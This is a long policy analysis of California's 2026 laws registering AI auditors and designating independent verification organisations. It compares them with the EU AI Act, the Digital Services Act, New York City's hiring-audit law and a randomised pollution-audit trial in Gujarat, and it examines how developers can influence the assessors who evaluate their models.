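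SB 813 originally concerned how long occupational therapists keep patient records, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which collects the official summaries of each version. Lawmakers replaced that text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private bodies, called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", for three years at a time. These bodies would have certified AI models as acceptably safe and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short.

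In the first AI version, certification would have given a developer sued for injury or property damage an affirmative defence, which would defeat the claim even if the plaintiff proved the harm. A later version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff would have had to disprove. Lawmakers then removed the presumption, and the final law treats an audit as one piece of evidence among others.

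Removing the liability shield took away a strong reason for developers to seek certification. It also helped injured people, who under the earlier versions could have lost their case because of a mistaken certificate.

The bill's next version would have created a seven-member standards commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission would have written two sets of standards for AI systems, a lower set for compliance with state law and a higher set for identifying systems that "substantially exceed" the legal minimum. IVOs would have specialised in applying the higher set.

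Lawmakers dropped the commission and both sets of standards in the last two months before passage. The agency must now publish criteria for choosing assessors and may refer to standards that other bodies have written, but it doesn't have to write a standard for the models themselves. Two IVOs could therefore test the same model against different benchmarks, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the law.

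### Which work counts as a covered AI audit

The definition of a covered AI audit determines who must register, and it also changed during drafting. AB 1405 first covered only audits that state statute required an independent third party to perform. California had no such requirement for private companies, so almost nobody would have had to register. A later draft of SB 813 covered audits of whether a model met the minimum safety, reliability or security requirements in state law. The final wording in both laws refers to the company's controls, processes and systems.

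In a hypothetical case set in 2029, a large San Francisco developer promises in its SB 53 framework that a filter will block requests for help with biological weapons and that a senior manager will approve each release. Three outsiders examine the company or its model.

The first is a firm that the developer hires to check whether it has followed its framework. The firm must register because this check is a covered AI audit. It assesses the approval process and the filter, which are controls the company needs in order to comply with SB 53. The audit is covered even though California does not require it, because the definition requires only the controls, not the audit itself, to be necessary for compliance.

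The second is an evaluator that the developer asks to test how much the model knows about dangerous viruses with the filter switched off. This test is probably not a covered audit, because the evaluator is measuring the model rather than assessing the company's controls. Even if the framework promises outside testing of this kind, the evaluator is carrying out part of the company's safety process, whereas an auditor would check whether the company had carried it out.

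The answer could change if the developer asked the same evaluator to test the filter. The filter is a "system" that the developer has put in place for the model and needs in order to keep a promise that the law enforces. If the evaluator reported that the filter met the promise in the framework, its work would look much like a covered audit. Evaluators often test a model's abilities and safeguards in one engagement, so some may register to be safe.

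The third is a university researcher who tests the public version of the model and publishes a paper on its errors in medical advice. Her study is not a covered audit because it examines the model's answers, not the controls that SB 53 requires. She also has no client, so she does not meet AB 1405's definition of an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system "on behalf of a third party".

It would be harder to classify a paper in which she compared the developer's conduct with its framework and concluded that the company had broken its promises. The ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered AI audit, and the definition of such an audit does not mention a client. Read literally, the law might require her to register, although the registry is meant for auditors who work for others. A court would probably reject that reading, and the agency could rule it out in its regulations, but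 until then critics have a reason to worry.

It is also unclear whether an auditor working for the San Francisco company under Illinois law would have to register in California. Illinois and California require nearly identical frameworks, so the auditor would examine many of the same controls. But AB 1405 does not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" audits required by other statutes that become operative before its own effective dates, and Illinois audits begin in January 2028, a year before California's ban. The auditor could argue that this clause excuses it from registering, if the words "any other statute" include other states' statutes.

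### The objection that registration came too early

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that AB 1405, a bill to register AI auditors, was "premature and fundamentally flawed" because comprehensive audit standards and qualified auditors did not yet exist.

In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in 2026, the Chamber and three technology associations argued that auditors need to be more than third parties. They wrote that an auditor should also belong to a profession with recognised credentials, a duty of confidentiality and real consequences for misconduct, and that companies and courts should have clear standards for judging the auditor's reports. They described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent".

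A Chamber witness also warned that a registry without standards would encourage poor audits and breed distrust, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third-party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), an AI-written summary of a hearing. The final law makes this worry more plausible by requiring auditors to show their registration number on all advertising for covered audits, since customers could mistake the number for a mark of quality. The agency must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement, but the statement appears on the agency's website, not in the advertising.

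Supporters answered that the industry already existed and needed rules to grow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) cited firms such as Holistic AI and Babl, which emerged largely because a 2021 New York City law required audits of hiring software. It also cited a KPMG survey of more than 1,800 companies, in which 91% of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure the ethical use of AI.

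This evidence shows that a legal requirement can create a supply of auditors, but it shows less about frontier models. Checking hiring software for bias is a narrower job than deciding whether a company has kept its promises about biological weapons, and firms that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

The committee's staff gave a better reply in 2026. California lawmakers had repeatedly proposed compulsory AI audits but failed to enact them, partly because industry objected that nobody could tell which auditors were competent or honest. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may conduct audits and how auditors should behave. On this view, the Chamber had given a good reason to regulate auditors first.

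The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, made a similar case for passing both bills together. SB 813's commission would write the standards, and AB 1405 would register the people who apply them. But the Chamber also opposed the commission unless lawmakers amended the bill. It argued that the commission's seven members could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI, and that established standards bodies, which draw on thousands of experts, should write the standards instead.

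Lawmakers dropped the commission, so the final laws only partly meet the Chamber's objection. They set rules on conflicts of interest, competence and record-keeping, and they allow more than two years before registration becomes compulsory. They still do not define what a model or developer must achieve to pass. Without such a standard, registration can help customers see who is auditing and by what method, but it cannot make two auditors' conclusions comparable.

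Other trade groups objected to California acting alone. The Business Software Alliance said the laws would create state-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements.

### European rules and the international standard

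The EU AI Act regulates assessors most closely where it lets them keep a product off the market. These assessors, called notified bodies, are organisations that an EU country has approved to check products and has reported to the European Commission. Providers need a notified body's certificate for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already require outside certification, such as many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring software, the provider checks its own system.

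A notified body must be independent of the provider, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessment staff may not take part in designing, developing, marketing or using the systems concerned, and the body may not sell consultancy that would compromise its judgement. It must have liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability. National authorities can restrict, suspend or withdraw its status, and the Commission can investigate its competence.

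These rules are stronger than California's, and they suit a body whose refusal can block a sale. But the Act gives notified bodies no role in approving general-purpose models.

The Digital Services Act takes another approach with online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 makes each of them pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The platform chooses the auditor, and no public body has to license that auditor first. The auditor must have proven expertise and meet three specific tests of independence:

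- It has sold the platform no other services related to the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months, and it promises not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It has not carried out these audits for the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.
- Its fee does not depend on the result.

California has an equivalent only for the fee rule, and it applies only to IVOs. AB 1405 doesn't limit how long an auditor can keep the same client. It would also let a firm sell consulting work to a developer soon after the audit, unless the prospect of that work was already a conflict of interest.

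Article 37 also makes the audit harder to ignore. The auditor must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to explain how it will carry them out or justify not doing so. The platform must send the full report to the authorities and publish a version that may omit confidential material.

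| Assessor | Who admits it | Must anyone hire it? | Main limits on ties to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered AI auditor, AB 1405 | State registry, with no entrance test | No | No auditing its own work; no job talks during the audit; 12-month bar on certain former employees |
| IVO, SB 813 | State agency, using published criteria | No | No dependence on the client; fee cannot depend on the result |
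| Notified body, AI Act | National authority | Yes, for some high-risk products | No part in designing, selling or using the systems; no compromising consultancy |
| Platform auditor, Digital Services Act | Nobody; the platform chooses | Yes, every year | No related services for 12 months before or after; ten-year limit; fee cannot depend on the result |
| Certification body, ISO/IEC 42006 | Accreditation body, if it seeks accreditation | No | No consultancy on management systems |

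The last row concerns ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation handles AI. Companies can pay a certification body to confirm that they meet it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI. It builds on an older standard for certifiers of all kinds of management systems, which prohibits them from selling consultancy on such systems. A national accreditation body can check that a certifier meets these requirements.

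ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in the same month as the California hearings, which weakens the Chamber's claim that no professional framework existed. But the standard covers only audits of a company's procedures, not the safety of its models.

California's laws allow for the use of ISO/IEC 42006 but do not require it. SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable, and auditors who register under AB 1405 can name ISO standards in their operating procedures. A certifier accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 would still have to register with the state if it also checked the controls a developer needs under SB 53.

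## Leverage: which rule changes the outcome

Under the laws described so far, an assessor's finding seldom forces anyone to change a model. A legislature that wants to go further could add duties for developers or for assessors. If it can pass only one rule at a time, it should start with whichever would reduce harm to the public more, but people disagree about which that is.

### The case for starting with developers

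Usually only the developer can retrain a model, add a safeguard or hold back a release. An assessor who discovers that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon can report it, but the danger remains until the developer acts. A rule that makes developers fix serious flaws therefore reduces the risk directly, while a rule about assessors reduces it only if developers act on their findings.

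A developer cannot fix a flaw it has not found, and it may not look very hard if finding one would force it to delay a profitable release. A duty to fix serious flaws works best when someone with less to lose from a delay also looks for them.

Frontier developers are also few and easy to identify. Governments often turn to intermediaries when wrongdoers are hard to catch. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes how the internet let individuals cause substantial harm at a distance while staying hard to identify, so lawmakers looked to the companies that carried or hosted their material. Frontier developers have offices, lawyers and large revenues, so a regulator can deal with them directly.

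The number of developers may grow, since training is getting cheaper and anyone with the skill can modify a model whose weights are public. Zittrain's history recounts that the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software. Newer programs often had no central website or service for a court to shut down. A rule for developers could fail in the same way once altered copies of a model circulate. A rule for assessors would do little better, because a person who strips the safeguards from an open model is unlikely to hire an auditor.

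Developers also hold most of the information, including the training data, the internal test results and the records of how staff and customers use the model. A government can demand these from the developer more easily than it can reconstruct them from outside.

A company may have the information and still interpret it badly. Apollo Research warns that internal auditors may go easy on a project because they do not want colleagues to think they are slowing it down. It adds that competition and antitrust concerns usually limit a developer's internal team to the company's own systems, while an outside assessor can compare several companies. An outsider might therefore recognise a weakness in one developer's model from having seen it in another's. Apollo sells this kind of work, but its point about comparison applies to any assessor with more than one client.

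Assessors depend on developers for most of their power, because developers decide which version of a model an outsider can test, for how long and with what tools, unless a law or contract sets those terms. Even highly skilled evaluators licensed by the state would find little without access to the models.

The law can give assessors a right of access, as Illinois does by requiring developers to hand over the materials an auditor reasonably needs. This is the usual answer to the claim that assessors must always be weak, and it is a good one. But this right also imposes a duty on developers, so a law about assessors alone would not be enough.

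### The case for starting with assessors

A regulator can enforce a duty only if it can tell when a company has broken it. For AI, that may mean knowing whether a filter blocks dangerous requests or whether staff skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. A regulator without technical staff or access has to rely on the developer's word. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) explains that gatekeepers in financial markets promised to solve a similar problem by obtaining information about wrongdoers at a reasonable cost, which courts and regulators had struggled to do.

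Governments can also evaluate AI models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, and the European Commission can demand access to them. But these bodies need people who could earn far more at the companies they examine, and the Commission can itself call on outside experts. Public testing reduces the need for private assessors, but the government still depends on people with the right skills.

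The other argument for regulating assessors is that the market may not reward careful audits. A careful audit and a careless one can both end in a clean report, and the difference may show only after an accident. If customers cannot tell them apart, the careless firm can charge less and take the careful firm's business. Rules on competence and methods are supposed to prevent this.

The problem is worse for AI because assessors lack an agreed vocabulary. Langenbucher points out that accountants' terms, such as "going concern", have a settled meaning, while researchers still dispute what "fairness" and "explainability" mean. Few people would know what to conclude from a certificate calling a model "robust", whereas investors broadly know how to read an auditor's report on a company's accounts.

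Choi (1998) gives a reason to doubt that the state needs to step in. He argues in *Market Lessons For Gatekeepers* that contract alone should, in many situations, give a certifier standing between producers and purchasers enough incentive to screen products accurately, though he accepts that markets may fail. A certifier that approves bad products will lose customers once buyers notice.

This works better for toasters than for frontier models, because the developer pays for the assessment but the people who rely on it include members of the public who never bought the model and might suffer from a cyberattack carried out with it. A developer may even prefer a careless assessor. In corporate compliance, *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Eckstein and Shapira, 2024) finds that outside advisers who investigate companies and verify their claims rarely face lawsuits, even after huge failures, and that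 private arrangements do not hold them to account either.

So the market argument gives a good reason to regulate assessors, but it does not show that doing so will change what developers release.

### When gatekeepers work

The law professor Reinier Kraakman took up a more general version of this problem. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they neither started nor mainly profited from but could have prevented. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain sets out his four conditions for using such people as gatekeepers:

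- The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that a state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to stop the misconduct.
- Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else the wrongdoer could hire.
- Legal rules can lead gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Frontier AI only partly meets the condition about penalties. State fines are small compared with frontier developers' revenues, but lawmakers set them, so the obvious first remedy is to raise them. No penalty, however large, can directly deter a company from releasing a system with a flaw it does not know about, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company owns.

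Assessors' private incentives look inadequate. In the standard theory, an auditor with many clients would lose more from a scandal than it could gain by helping one client cheat. Langenbucher lists several ways this can fail to hold. For example, one client's fees may come to matter more to the auditor than its reputation, and outsiders may never learn that the audit was bad. New AI assessors have even less to lose because they are still building a reputation, and some may find it rational to win business by pleasing clients. A non-profit that takes no fees has less reason to please the companies it assesses, though it may still worry about losing access.

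AI assessors cannot reliably prevent a release. Financial auditors have power because the law requires public companies to obtain an audit, so a company faces real trouble if its auditor refuses to sign. No frontier AI law gives assessors comparable power over a release, and a developer that dislikes one assessor can choose another. A legislature could create that power by forbidding developers to release a model without an assessor's approval, but that would be a rule for developers.

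Even an assessor with a veto would miss some problems. Apollo Research accepts that behavioural tests do not guarantee safety and that developers might overfit to audits by training a model to pass the known tests without making it safer. Kraakman's condition requires reliable prevention, which nobody can yet promise for a frontier model.

Whether assessors can detect flaws at a reasonable cost depends mostly on their access to the model. Langenbucher describes a debate among researchers over whether "black-box" access is enough. With black-box access, an auditor can question a model and study its answers but cannot see how it works inside. "White-box" access adds the weights, the training data and the ability to run the model in a controlled setting, which is closer to what a financial auditor gets. A law can make detection cheaper by guaranteeing better access, though the duty to provide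 it would again fall on the developer.

A badly designed rule can also make gatekeepers look less carefully. Zittrain describes two American cases about defamatory messages that users posted online. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability because the court believed that it did not screen what users uploaded. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy did screen its message boards. The judge recognised that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress later overrode the decision by statute, but an auditor held responsible only for the parts of an AI system it examined would have a similar incentive to examine fewer parts.

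Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people. An assessor who will be blamed for approving a dangerous model, but not for delaying a harmless one, has a strong incentive to delay. Langenbucher expects cautious AI gatekeepers facing strict liability to monitor too much and recommend more compliance work than clients need.

By these conditions, AI assessors need regulation but cannot yet act as gatekeepers. Kraakman allowed for different kinds of gatekeeping, and AI assessors are better suited to some than others. In Zittrain's summary, a bouncer turns away clients who fail some simple test, a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship, and a whistleblower alerts the authorities. An evaluator with a veto before release would be a bouncer. An embedded evaluator is closest to a chaperone, and can sometimes persuade a company to fix a problem despite having no power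 to stop the company.

Auditors don't need a veto to act as whistleblowers, but someone in authority has to hear their warnings, and neither Illinois nor California requires them to report their findings to officials. A rule requiring auditors to send serious findings directly to a regulator would have some leverage of its own, provided the regulator could act on those findings.

### Langenbucher's account of AI gatekeepers

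Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, divides AI gatekeepers into three groups by what keeps them honest. Established auditors and law firms have a reputation to protect, but they may also sell consulting to the companies they check. Specialist start-ups know the technology but have little reputation yet and usually face little public oversight. Publicly accredited bodies, such as the notified bodies under the EU AI Act, answer to a supervisor who can check their competence and independence.

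She finds that most of these gatekeepers are optional and so lose their main source of leverage. An assessor cannot stop a company by refusing to cooperate if the company can choose not to hire one. When she wrote in May 2026, New York City's law on hiring software was the only enforceable American law that explicitly required an external AI audit. Illinois has since passed its own requirement.

Langenbucher expects many companies to hire gatekeepers anyway. Investors and business customers cannot see how carefully a company manages its AI, and an outside certificate can reassure them. Good records from an assessment may also help a company defend itself in court. She thinks this pressure is weaker when companies sell to consumers, because it may be cheaper to sell a poor product and pay for the occasional lawsuit. Market pressure is probably weaker still for catastrophic risks, since many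 potential victims are not customers.

She rejects strict liability for AI gatekeepers, largely because their standards are still unsettled, and proposes more transparency and better governance instead. Assessors would publish their general methods and testing standards so that outsiders could compare them. They would also issue a short certificate or score for each company, explaining what they had tested but keeping confidential how the company met the requirement.

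She acknowledges that publishing methods gives competitors something an assessor may have spent years developing, and that publishing them early could make poor methods the standard. She accepts these drawbacks because an assessor's failures might otherwise be impossible to see. But a short score suits a narrow question, such as whether a lending tool treats two groups equally, better than a frontier model, where the important finding may be a strange behaviour that nobody planned to measure.

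Under Langenbucher's governance proposals, assessors would need to be accredited and independent, and the companies they assess would need something like an audit committee, the group of directors to whom a financial auditor can report concerns without going through management. Langenbucher admits that directors who are both independent and knowledgeable about AI are hard to find, and suggests that a board member or an internal team could act as a bridge. Such a channel would make it harder for managers to hide a bad finding. Because it would have to exist inside the developer, even this plan for regulating gatekeepers needs some rules for their clients.

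### An illustrative calculation

A simple formula shows how these rules interact. The numbers are invented and do not estimate the real risk of any model.

Harm prevented = p × d × i × a

Here p is the chance that a model has a serious flaw, d the chance that an assessor detects it, i the chance that the assessor reports it honestly, and a the chance that the developer or a regulator acts on the report in time. Each of the last three is conditional on the step before it. The result is the chance that an assessment prevents harm from a given model.

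Suppose p is 0.10, d is 0.6, i is 0.5 and a is 0.4. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a serious flaw. Assessors detect 60 of those flaws and honestly report 30, and someone acts on 12 of the reports.

| Scenario | i | a | Harm prevented | Per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0120 | 12 |
| More honest reporting | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.0216 | 21.6 |
| More action on findings | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0270 | 27 |
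| Both improvements | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0486 | 48.6 |
| More action, but more pressure on assessors | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0108 | 10.8 |

A rule that makes developers act on findings does more here than a rule that makes assessors report honestly, but only because action starts from a lower level. If the starting values of i and a were swapped, the rule for assessors would do more. A legislature should therefore find out where most flaws currently slip through before deciding whom to regulate.

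Making both improvements prevents about four times as much harm as making neither. The combined gain is also larger than the sum of the separate gains, because each extra honest report prevents more harm when somebody will act on it. This is the best argument for regulating both parties.

The last row shows how a strict rule for developers can backfire. If a bad finding would force a developer to delay its release, the developer has more reason to press the assessor for a favorable one. It might cut the testing short, argue over the wording or hire someone more agreeable next time. If the chance of honest reporting falls to 0.2, the stricter rule prevents slightly less harm than the original arrangement did. With a at 0.9, i has to stay above about 0.22 for the rule to help. A legislature can reduce this danger by protecting assessors before or when it attaches serious consequences to their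 findings.

The formula leaves out one important advantage of regulating developers. Good rules might lead them to build safer models, which would lower p. Assessments would then prevent less harm because there would be fewer flaws to find, even though the public would be safer. It is therefore better to count the remaining flaws as well. At the starting point, 88 models in 1,000 still have a serious flaw that nobody has dealt with. If better development practices cut p to 0.08 and nothing else changed, that number would fall to about 70, while the number of models from which assessments prevent harm would fall from 12 to just under ten.

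Audits might help here too. Apollo Research argues that a developer may become more careful when it expects an audit. However, the formula treats an assessment that misses a flaw as having no effect. A false pass, meaning a favourable finding on a model that should have failed, can do harm if it makes customers or officials less cautious.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried a compulsory AI audit on a smaller scale. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that screens or ranks people for jobs and promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool. The main duties fall on the employer, who usually did not build the software.

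The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. If it advances 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, women have an "impact ratio" of 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also largely leaves auditors to decide how to gain access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

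Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains the theory behind the law. Job-seekers would read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, and employers would then switch to less biased software. In the formula, the pressure to act would come from job-seekers.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted one that the students could find. They also found 13 notices telling applicants about the tools.

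The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it in ways the law does not cover. The final version of the law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that standard. An applicant who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is exempt or ignoring the law.

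Later counts were not much better. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits of individual tools, with audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Critics, including some of the auditors themselves, argued that the audits did not fully evaluate the tools.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the work of the city's enforcement office from July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The office handled complaints poorly and made mistakes when it checked companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential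 non-compliance, while the city had found one.

The office had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. The office relied on complaints, but an applicant who does not know that software rejected her has no reason to complain. The employers who most needed checking could therefore avoid attention by not disclosing their use of the software.

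The law changed some employers' behaviour without any enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some stopped using AI hiring tools altogether. That helped applicants only if the human recruiters who replaced the software were fairer, but it shows that a duty on the company using a system can matter more than the audit itself.

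Local Law 144 also shows that the formula needs a term for the chance that an assessment happens. If only a quarter of flawed models reach an assessor, the starting figure of 12 per 1,000 falls to 3, however good the assessor is. To fix this, New York mostly needed clearer rules about who had to be audited and an office that looked for employers who had not been audited; a register of competent auditors would not have solved the problem.

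Frontier developers should be easier to find than New York's employers, since there are far fewer of them and the thresholds for computing power and revenue leave less room for argument about who is covered. A developer that files nothing in Illinois will be easy to notice. But New York's experience gives reason to doubt that publication alone will produce safer models. Most job applicants need work too much to turn down a job over an impact ratio, and most potential victims of a cyberattack have no say over which model the attacker uses.

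### Do mandates encourage the bare minimum?

Critics of compulsory audits worry that companies will do only what the law requires. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that a mandate can make it harder for assessors "to get the buy-in they need to make ...". He and his colleagues concluded in their guidelines for policymakers that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment just to meet a legal requirement.

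An assessor often learns the most from engineers who volunteer what worries them. If the company sees the assessment as a legal chore, its lawyers may tell those engineers to answer only the questions asked. The assessor would then find fewer faults, and the company might fix only those that could lead to a penalty.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, worries about performative testing, in which a company tests its model to reassure the public without really trying to find problems. She says strong legal requirements can prevent this. A law can require tests that a company might otherwise avoid because it expects to fail them.

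New York's experience partly supports both O'Shaughnessy and Bauer-Kahan. The law required a narrow measurement and the audits were narrow, as O'Shaughnessy would predict. But the law was also weak, with no pass mark and little enforcement, so it does not test Bauer-Kahan's claim about strong laws. Without any requirement, many employers would probably have published nothing.

The effect of requiring outside assessment depends largely on what a developer would have done without the rule. Anthropic lets a METR team work inside the company although no law requires it, and a mandate could weaken that arrangement if managers began giving assessors only the legal minimum. Where a developer allows no serious outside testing, there is no voluntary access to lose, and the public would learn more than it knows now even if the developer cooperated grudgingly.

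The content of the minimum matters too. A company can do well in the Illinois audit by promising little in its framework. A mandate to test for specified dangers, with enough access and time, would be harder to satisfy with an empty exercise, but it would still miss dangers nobody had thought to specify. In their guidelines, O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues recommend that audits also examine the incentives inside AI companies, which a fixed list of tests would not reveal.

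Officials often treat a company more leniently if it relied on outside experts. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that officials should do so only if those experts face a real threat of liability or at least have to be transparent about their work, which would make superficial assessments less attractive. Applied to AI, this would mean that a developer could not earn leniency after an accident with a flattering report from an assessor whose methods nobody could check.

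## Independence: who chooses, pays and admits the assessor

An assessor's honesty matters more once a bad finding can delay a release or bring a penalty. Without ever asking for a favourable result, a developer can influence the finding by choosing the assessor, paying it, deciding what it sees and controlling what it publishes.

People in the field describe AI companies' influence on assessors as mild but constant. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Bauer-Kahan, the author of AB 1405, has heard evaluators say they must be careful because they want a company to "let us back in", Jefferson Public Radio reports. These accounts are good evidence that assessors have a motive to go easy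 on companies, but neither includes an example of a softened finding or shows how often assessors soften them.

### Four kinds of influence

A developer that selects its own assessor, as Illinois allows, can choose a firm that doesn't run the test the developer is most worried about failing. It can also hire several firms and publicise only the most favourable report, unless a law requires it to disclose every report.

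This kind of selection can mislead the public even if every assessor is honest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that four assessors each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and that their mistakes are independent. A developer with such a model has a 10% chance of a false pass if it hires one assessor. If it hires all four and publishes only the most favourable result, the chance rises to about 34%, because the chance that all four catch the danger is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A ban on paying for favourable results would not prevent this.

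The developer may also have a say over individual staff. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, is one of the four assessors that OpenAI engaged in November. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each employee it sends to work inside the company, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI has good reason to check who handles its unreleased models, but Transluce might leave an outspoken critic off the team if it expected OpenAI to reject her.

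The usual safeguard on payment is a fee that does not depend on the result. SB 813 has such a rule, and OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it never makes payment contingent on results. It offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, and some decline. A fixed fee removes the direct reward for a favourable result, but the assessor may still want the developer to hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor has to ask whether its business will "dry up" after an unfavourable report.

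Other financial ties can be much larger than a fee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which suggests good motives. But an assessor whose owners might sell it to the company it examines has a financial interest that a rule on fees does not cover.

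A developer that controls access can also limit what an assessor sees, for example by introducing the assessor only to cautious employees. The assessor may then find nothing wrong and write an accurate report that misleads readers who don't know what the assessor wasn't shown. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators.

Access is also harder to replace than money, because a donor can pay an assessor's salaries but only the developer can provide its unreleased model. The problem is smaller when a company publishes a model's weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels most of the assessments it lists "Partnership", but it labels those of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement".

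The developer's last chance to influence a finding comes at publication. According to contract excerpts in OpenAI's 2025 post, outside assessors needed the company's written approval before publishing. Under the contracts, the outputs of unreleased models were confidential. The contract terms were confidential too, so an assessor could not freely explain the limits on its work.

OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and others published reports after such reviews. But a researcher who knows that the company must approve her paper may soften a finding in the first draft without being asked to, and readers could not tell that she had.

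### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such arrangements change findings comes from audits of industrial pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to commission outside audits. An auditor checked a plant's air and water pollution three times a year and reported to the state's environmental regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, much as an AI developer does under the Illinois law.

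Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement. The sample was 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one, according to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials. The new system had four parts:

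- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent agencies went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. About 29% of their audits wrongly reported that a plant's emissions were within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. That would bring the rate down to about 6%.

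The plants under the new system also reduced their pollution. This reduction depended on the regulator using the audits to enforce the law, which gave plants a reason to fear an honest report. In 2015 the regulator issued guidelines that made random assignment compulsory, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Every treated plant got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The bonus started a year later, but comparing the two years would not isolate its effect either, because auditors and plants had also had a year to get used to the new system.

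The uncertainty matters for AI because some parts of the package would be much easier to copy than others. If the repeat measurements produced most of the effect, a state could let developers go on choosing their assessors and simply repeat a sample of the tests, but these spot checks would achieve much less than the full package if most of the effect came from random assignment.

The incentive problem seen in Gujarat probably applies to AI too. The auditors there were professionals with legal duties, and many still reported the numbers their clients wanted. A frontier developer has more money at stake than a factory in Surat, so it has at least as much reason to want a lenient assessor.

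The remedy is harder to transfer to AI. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second technician can take it again. AI assessors often have no limit to compare a result with, and they disagree about what to measure. An official with the same model version and settings could repeat a narrow test, such as how often a filter blocks requests about weapons. It would be much harder to re-check a judgement that an embedded evaluator formed over weeks of talking to engineers. A bonus for accuracy has the same problem, because someone has to know the right answer before paying it.

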